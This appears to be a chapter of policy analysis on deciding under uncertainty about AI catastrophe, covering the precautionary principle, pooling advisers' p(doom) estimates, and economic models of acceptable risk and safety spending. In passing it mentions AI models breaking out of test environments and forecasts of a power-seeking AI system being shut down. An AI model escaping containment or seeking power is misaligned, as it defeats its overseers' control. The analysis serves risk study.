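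A late pause is safe only if developers can contain the finished system while they study it. This is a significant assumption, because AI models broke out of test environments in 2026. If containment might fail, some precautions have to come earlier, when people know less about what they are guarding against. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments preserve their options, because there is deep uncertainty about what very advanced AI will be able to do and how best to reduce its risks. Training inspectors before anyone needs them, for example, commits a government to very little.

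### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties favor caution through the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong forms. Sunstein (2003) treats the two very differently in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

Proof of harm often comes too late, so the weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for putting off a cost-effective measure against serious or irreversible damage. Governments agreed to this in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Sunstein accepts it but calls it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand proof before they will act. It means only that the alarm threshold is below 100%, so it doesn't help anyone choose between 10% and 0.1%.

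The strong form adds the premises that anyone whose activity might be dangerous should have to prove it safe, and that the activity should stop until they do. A group of environmentalists endorsed the first premise in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration. Applied to AI, the strong form would forbid a company from releasing a model until it had shown that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A new drug may kill patients through side effects, but withholding it may kill patients it would have cured, so a regulator cannot prove either choice safe. The same is true of the decision to release an AI model that helps attackers break into computers but also helps defenders find the weaknesses first.

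He thinks people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. A person killed by an AI system would be an obvious victim, while a death from a disease that AI might have cured would seem normal.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form assigns the burden of proof and gives firms a clear message to research the risks they create. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because a regulator can apply the burden to new activities without also requiring proof that every alternative is safe. Asking the company for evidence also makes sense, since it knows the most about its own product.

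But Sunstein points out that the effect then depends on what the company has to prove. As the example of the cautious regulator showed, ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses could take more than 92,000 tests without a failure. A standard that no company can meet amounts to a ban. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence restrictions. Companies would still have to look for the danger, which is the best part of the strong form, but not every doubt would be a reason to stop.

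#### Preparing for the worst case

Sunstein does defend worst-case reasoning in some circumstances. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Averting Catastrophe*, he argues in a later book that governments may need the *maximin rule* when they lack important information and the worst outcome is too terrible to risk. The rule is to pick the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The book focuses on *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people know what could happen but can't say how likely it is.

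The maximin rule can give absurd advice. Suppose nobody can estimate the chance that a new medical AI tool will fail. If it fails, a hospital loses $5 million, and if it works, the hospital saves $3 billion. Maximin would have the hospital reject the tool to avoid a loss it could easily afford. The rule makes more sense when one option's worst result is far worse than the other's and the safer option gives up little. If the tool's failure could kill thousands of patients, and an older, safer tool would save nearly as much money, choosing the older one would be reasonable even if nobody knew the odds.

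Advanced AI meets only some of these conditions. Extinction is far worse than an ordinary loss. But a world without advanced AI could also end in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so the worst results of the two options might be equally bad, in which case maximin can't choose between them. The gains from AI may also be too large to ignore. The rule is more helpful for narrow choices, such as whether to connect an AI system to nuclear weapons when a slower human procedure would do almost as well.

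### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Anyone willing to estimate the odds can argue for caution on a different basis:

- The best choice is the one with the best average result, after multiplying each outcome by its probability.
- Extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent all future generations from living.
- Therefore, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal.

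If someone counts a million billion future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to a thousand expected deaths. Numbers like these make almost any other aim of government unimportant by comparison.

A thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging* shows the problem. A stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and promises to save a thousand lives by magic in return. The passer-by puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion and refuses. The stranger then promises to save a thousand trillion trillion lives. Unless the passer-by's estimate of the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, paying now has the higher expected value. Almost everyone thinks paying would be foolish, so there must be something wrong with letting tiny probabilities of vast outcomes settle a decision.

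This objection has little force against a 2% risk, because 2% isn't tiny: it is twenty times the threshold at which the trucking company should check its brakes. A measure that removed a tenth of a 2% risk would have a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the measure would save 1.6 million lives on average, not counting anyone not yet born.

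The objection is much stronger at one in a million, the superforecasters' median estimate in 2022 for extinction by AI before 2030. A one-in-a-million chance that 8 billion people die still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which isn't negligible if the estimate is right. But people can hardly tell one in a million from one in a billion, which would mean only eight expected deaths. In the experiment with college graduates, a different question format and a few examples changed the median answer by a factor of 750,000. At such low probabilities, the precaution's possible side effects matter just as much. If a treaty to stop AI had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war that killed everyone, it would do as much harm as good.

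A decision-maker could ignore any probability below some cutoff. But Taleb and colleagues are right that small risks add up, so a sensible cutoff would apply to the total risk a policy allows over its lifetime, not to each product separately. If companies release 200 AI models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator should consider the combined risk of about 2%.

Even when a risk is large, one person's effect on it can be tiny. Someone who gives up a career to work on AI safety might lower a 2% risk by only one part in a hundred million. The Pascal's mugging objection then applies to that person's choice, but not to a government whose rules cover every AI company.

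### When the numbers are too poor to use

All of this assumes that estimates like 2% and one in a million are meaningful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government needs good reasons to restrict people, and that these estimates aren't good reasons because they rest on neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory.

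Shendruk (2026) agrees in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She adds that combining many baseless numbers just produces one baseless number.

Harford doubts that even an accurate risk estimate would help much. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company unprepared. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 2% still wouldn't know whether to protect power stations, laboratories or elections.

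The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the decision. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the probability takes the same action as one who is sure the probability is below 1 in 1,000. If that assumption is unreasonable, leaving it unstated doesn't justify it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that giving probabilities to unique events helps people communicate and reason when there are no similar cases to count. It partly agrees with Harford, holding that policymakers gain more from identifying the warning signs of a catastrophe than from knowing the exact spread of p(doom) figures.

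#### Does doubt favour caution?

Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from unreliable models. They argue that the less we trust a model, the more likely an extreme result becomes, so people who doubt climate models should want stricter climate policy.

Doubt about a probability can raise the risk that a decision-maker should use. Suppose the best guess for a catastrophe is 1%, but 0.1% and 10% seem equally plausible. The average of the three is 3.7%, nearly four times the best guess. But doubt alone doesn't favour either side, because its effect depends on what the doubt is about. Someone who thinks that worried people are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and that this inflates the field's estimates, has a reason to lower the figure.

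#### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government doesn't need an estimate if it chooses measures that are worthwhile at any plausible level of risk. A reader on AI Snake Oil, which published their essay, quotes their recommendation that policies should be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call this approach *resilience* and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

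The resilience measures proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* include protecting democratic institutions and building the technical and political capacity for defence, according to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025). Backup systems for hospitals, for example, are useful in a power cut or an ordinary cyberattack, so they may pay for themselves even if AI never causes a disaster. Resilience also has support beyond those who doubt the dangers of advanced AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously and wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

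Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three complaints about extraordinary interventions: they tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass the normal process of government. The first complaint is weak when the harm is extinction, because nobody could respond afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their earlier essay that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

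The harder problem for resilience is that it may not be enough. The reader who quoted their recommendation, Aryeh Englander, asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Resilience measures pay for themselves and remove 5% of the danger. A strict licensing system for AI companies would cost $10 billion and remove 40% of what remains. The total expected cost, including the licensing system, would be:

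| Probability of catastrophe | No action | Resilience only | Resilience and licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | $4.75 billion | $12.85 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $19 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $95 billion | $67 billion |

Resilience beats doing nothing in every row, so a government can adopt it without settling the argument about p(doom). But licensing is worth adding if the probability is above about 2.6%, and a government that stops at resilience is betting that it is lower. The unreliability of the estimates is a good reason to start with resilience and to demand more evidence before adopting measures that are worthwhile only at high estimates, but it isn't a reason to rule those measures out.

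### When erring toward alarm is justified

Erring toward alarm is justified when the harm would be permanent, the precaution can be lifted, and people will use the extra time to learn about the danger or reduce it. The precaution should also be worthwhile even if the risk is at the low end of plausible estimates, after counting the people who would die waiting for AI's benefits. A few months of testing before releasing a powerful new model would usually qualify, if the tests can detect the danger and a less careful competitor doesn't release a similar model in the meantime.

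Erring toward alarm is not justified when the precaution might be as permanent as the harm, or when the precaution's own worst result is about as bad. It is also not justified when the danger is so improbable that nobody can distinguish its probability from zero, or when the estimate already includes a safety margin. A worldwide ban on advanced AI with no end date has at least the first of these problems because it would not be easy to lift, so uncertainty about AI's safety isn't enough to justify it.

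A permanent ban needs a high estimate of the danger to justify it. Yudkowsky, who with Nate Soares proposes a treaty of unlimited duration, puts the chance of extinction above 95%, according to Shendruk. Someone who believes that can support a ban without erring toward alarm, because the estimate itself is reason enough. For someone who puts the chance at 2%, the case for a permanent ban depends on how much weight they give to future generations and how sure they are that the ban would do no lasting damage.

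## Making a decision when the estimates disagree

Suppose a minister has to decide how to respond to the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. Three advisers estimate that risk at 0.1%, 2% and 20%, and the minister has checked that they all mean the same event and deadline. Months of argument might not bring the estimates much closer. The minister can still combine them, correct any that have a known bias, and find out which precautions depend on which adviser is right.

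### Three ways to pool the estimates

The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 7.4%, the median is 2%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The last figure comes from the advisers' odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 49 and 1 to 4. Multiplying 999, 49 and 4 gives 195,804, whose cube root is about 58, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58.

As with the survey of AI researchers, the arithmetic mean suits a minister who thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used it to combine a small group's answers about extinction by AI, because a lone extreme answer in a small group may represent a real faction among people in general. But one high number can dominate the mean. Without the 20% adviser, the minister's mean would be about 1%. In the *Conditional Trees* study, the average estimate of seven or eight superforecasters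 rose from 0.25% to 0.94% within a year, largely because one person went from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%.

The median would still be 2% if the most worried adviser had said 90%, but with only three advisers, the median is just the middle adviser's estimate.

The geometric mean of the odds suits advisers who have seen much the same evidence and whose errors are random, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If new evidence should multiply everyone's odds by four, the minister can update either the pooled estimate or each adviser's estimate before pooling again, and the answer will be the same. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the lowest adviser had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled estimate would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. This is a serious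 problem for estimates of AI risk, because people can hardly tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

The best method therefore depends on why the advisers disagree. When superforecasters and concerned experts debated AI risk for weeks, they mostly kept their positions because they started from different views of how the world changes. Their disagreement looks more like a dispute between rival theories than random error. That is a reason to use the arithmetic mean, though each theory doesn't necessarily deserve a third of the weight.

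### Correcting for bias

The minister should correct an estimate only with evidence of both the direction and the size of its bias. Suppose the adviser who said 20% admits to leaning high because missing a catastrophe would be so terrible, and has habitually overstated the odds of smaller dangers by a factor of about ten. The minister's alarm threshold already accounts for the harm a catastrophe would do, so the minister needs the adviser's actual belief. Dividing the odds by ten lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2.4%.

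Suppose also that the 0.1% adviser made the estimate in 2022 and assumed that AI would progress slowly. The expert panel's median estimate of the risk by 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A minister who is now convinced that progress will be rapid could therefore multiply the adviser's 0.1% by five to get 0.5%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
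|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates as reported | 7.4% | 2% | 1.7% |
| 20% corrected to 2.4% | 1.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% corrected to 0.5% | 7.5% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Both corrected | 1.6% | 2% | 1.4% |

Correcting the highest estimate cuts the arithmetic mean to a fifth, while correcting the lowest hardly changes it. After both corrections, the three methods give similar answers, so the minister no longer has to choose between them.

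Evidence this good is rare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) repeats a warning that forecasts of extinction on Metaculus are probably too low, because nobody will lose points for wrongly predicting survival. The warning gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For an adviser who works at an AI company, even the direction is unclear. In such cases the minister should leave the estimate unadjusted and ask how large the bias would have to be to change the decision.

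### Testing two precautions

Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion. The minister is considering a programme of safety tests that costs $100 billion, or 0.1% of the loss, and removes a fifth of the risk. A precaution is worthwhile when p is above K/(eL), so the tests break even at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe (0.1%/0.2). The minister is also considering a pause in AI development that costs $2 trillion, or 2% of the loss, and halves the risk. The pause breaks even at a 4% chance (2%/0.5).

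The table gives the average net benefit of each precaution on its own, using the estimates as reported.

| Probability of catastrophe | Safety tests | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (lowest adviser) | −$0.08 trillion | −$1.95 trillion |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | +$0.24 trillion | −$1.15 trillion |
| 2% (middle adviser and median) | +$0.30 trillion | −$1.00 trillion |
| 7.4% (arithmetic mean) | +$1.37 trillion | +$1.68 trillion |
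| 20% (highest adviser) | +$3.90 trillion | +$8.00 trillion |

Only the adviser with the lowest estimate would reject the tests. If that adviser is right, running them wastes $80 billion on average, but if the adviser with the highest estimate is right, skipping them loses $3.9 trillion. The tests are also worth running under every row of the bias table. The minister can therefore order them without settling which adviser is right, provided the estimates of the tests' cost and effect are sound.

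The decision to pause, by contrast, depends on the pooling method. A pause is justified under the arithmetic mean, but not under the median or the geometric mean of the odds. If the minister corrects the 20% estimate to 2.4%, a pause is not justified under any of the three.

Asking how much to trust the most worried adviser is more useful here than arguing about formulas. Suppose the minister gives that adviser some chance of being right and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. The average risk then passes 4% once that chance reaches about 16%. A minister who puts the chance at 5% should reject the pause, and one who puts it at 30% should accept the pause.

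The two precautions also overlap. Once the tests have removed a fifth of the danger, the pause halves only what is left, so it removes 40% of the original danger and its break-even point rises to 5%. The minister could look for a cheaper pause. Without the tests, a pause that halved the danger for less than $1 trillion would satisfy the middle adviser.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

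The minister's calculation includes AI's benefits only as part of the cost of a pause. Economists have built models that weigh those benefits against extinction directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

(yearly chance of extinction) × (value of a year of life) ≤ (growth rate)

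where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for Americans today, since US agencies' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life and people consume about $40,000. At a 1% yearly risk, the left side is 6%, so people should use the AI. At 2% it is 12%, so they should never start.

People who start at a 1% risk should eventually stop using the AI, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. When to stop depends on *risk aversion*, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and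 a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk.

Jones's second model is closer to the way people usually discuss p(doom). The whole risk arrives at once, when people adopt the AI, and the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI if everyone survives)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. In Jones's formula, with a risk aversion of 2 and future welfare discounted, the future is worth 325 years of today's consumption per person without AI and 341.7 years with it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because of the ceiling on well-being.

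Longer lives change the answer far more. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The acceptable risk is even higher in Bostrom's model for the same reason.

Growiec and Prettner use nearly the same equation, but at a risk aversion of 2 they get a far lower limit on the acceptable one-off risk of extinction. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount future welfare by 3% a year. The table compares this limit across the models.

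| Risk aversion | Jones, faster growth only | Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | | | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity should build such an AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage of their paper has 0.0028%, but their table and discussion have 0.28%.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years later.

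The 0.28% is weak evidence for a strict limit because it depends heavily on the value of being alive used in the model. Jones sets that value to match what US agencies use. Growiec and Prettner instead measure well-being from the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum for an American at little more than a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. With Jones's value in their equation, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%.

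These models can't replace the minister's own judgement. At a risk aversion of 2, a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable in one column of the table and two thousand times too high in another. The models do show which assumptions the minister needs to examine, namely whether well-being has a ceiling, how much a year of life is worth, and whether AI would lengthen lives.

Both also compare using AI only with not using it, although a government could wait and make it safer first. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden adds a pause for safety work to Jones's model, as well as economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that including this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones also points out that the models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the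 models suggest.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, the remaining decision is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head.

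Jones then assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and that people can spend a share s of their income on reducing it until then. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product of the three is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend almost 1.8% of their income.

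The full model gives much larger numbers. In it, money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk.

| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

The increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes almost entirely from a more optimistic assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. At the optimal level of spending in the full model, spending 1% more reduces the risk by about 0.28%, rather than 0.01%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI safety. If it were small enough, optimal spending would be zero even at a 1% risk. Jones ran the model ten million times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was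 zero.

These figures don't count effects on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. They reject the argument from future generations as a guide for democratic governments because it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

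Growiec and Prettner go further than Jones. At a risk aversion of 1, they calculate that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In their model consumption grows by 30% a year, so people who gave up seven-eighths of it would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The result has little bearing on what people could afford in an economy that grows by 2%.

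The case for spending more than the world does now is stronger than the case for any of these percentages. One percent of US output is nearly $300 billion a year. Worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI was about $50 million in 2020, according to an estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite. Spending has grown since then, but a government could multiply it many times and still spend far less than 1% of output. It could then measure what the extra money achieved before deciding whether to spend more.

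### Which answers would change the decision

The minister may also be able to get more information before deciding on the pause. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find the questions whose answers would most improve forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate. They then used the answers to write 75 questions precise enough for someone to judge later.

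Eight superforecasters from the earlier eight-week debate about AI risk spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these questions, and 11 concerned experts each answered a random few. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

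The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which here means how much the answer would change a person's forecast, on average. A question scores highly if it asks about an event that is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. The score is the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average, so a question whose answer removed all of it would score 100%.

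One superforecaster, for example, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and thought there was a 0.5% chance of an event that would raise it to 10%. The event therefore accounted for 0.05% (0.5% × 10%), half of the total estimated risk. If it didn't happen, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. On the researchers' measure, learning whether the event would happen would remove about 25% of this person's uncertainty.

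The highest-ranked questions were:

| Deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (3.6%) | The same question (1.3%) |
| 2050 to 2070 | AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat (6.3%) | No AI system is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 (14.7%) |

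The experts didn't rate the question about a million deaths. In general, superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI.

The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecaster in the example above accounted for most of the group's 3.6% score for the top question about 2030, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The superforecasters agreed more widely about another question, whether experts will conclude that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. The evidence that the interviews were worth the effort is stronger. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters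 as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

Several bad signs together could persuade even sceptics to support drastic measures. The researchers asked superforecasters about every combination of four events: the two in the superforecasters' column of the table, the conclusion about pathogens, and developers having to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power. The group's average estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

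The minister should pay for an answer only if it could change the decision. Superforecasters gave a 38% chance that developers would have to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, and on average thought this would multiply the risk by 2.4. If the minister starts at 2% and applies the same multiplier, the estimate will rise to 4.8% if the shutdown happens and fall to about 0.3% if it doesn't. The pause breaks even at 4%, so at 4.8% it would have an average net benefit of $400 billion. A 38% chance of that benefit is worth about $150 billion, which is the most the minister should pay to learn the answer now. The answer is worth much less if it comes in 2050, so the minister would do better to fund tests that could reveal power-seeking early.

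By contrast, superforecasters thought that an AI passing a well-known version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, would multiply the risk by only 1.1. That would raise the minister's estimate from 2% to 2.2%, which is still too low to justify the pause, so for this decision the minister should pay nothing to find out whether an AI will pass the test.
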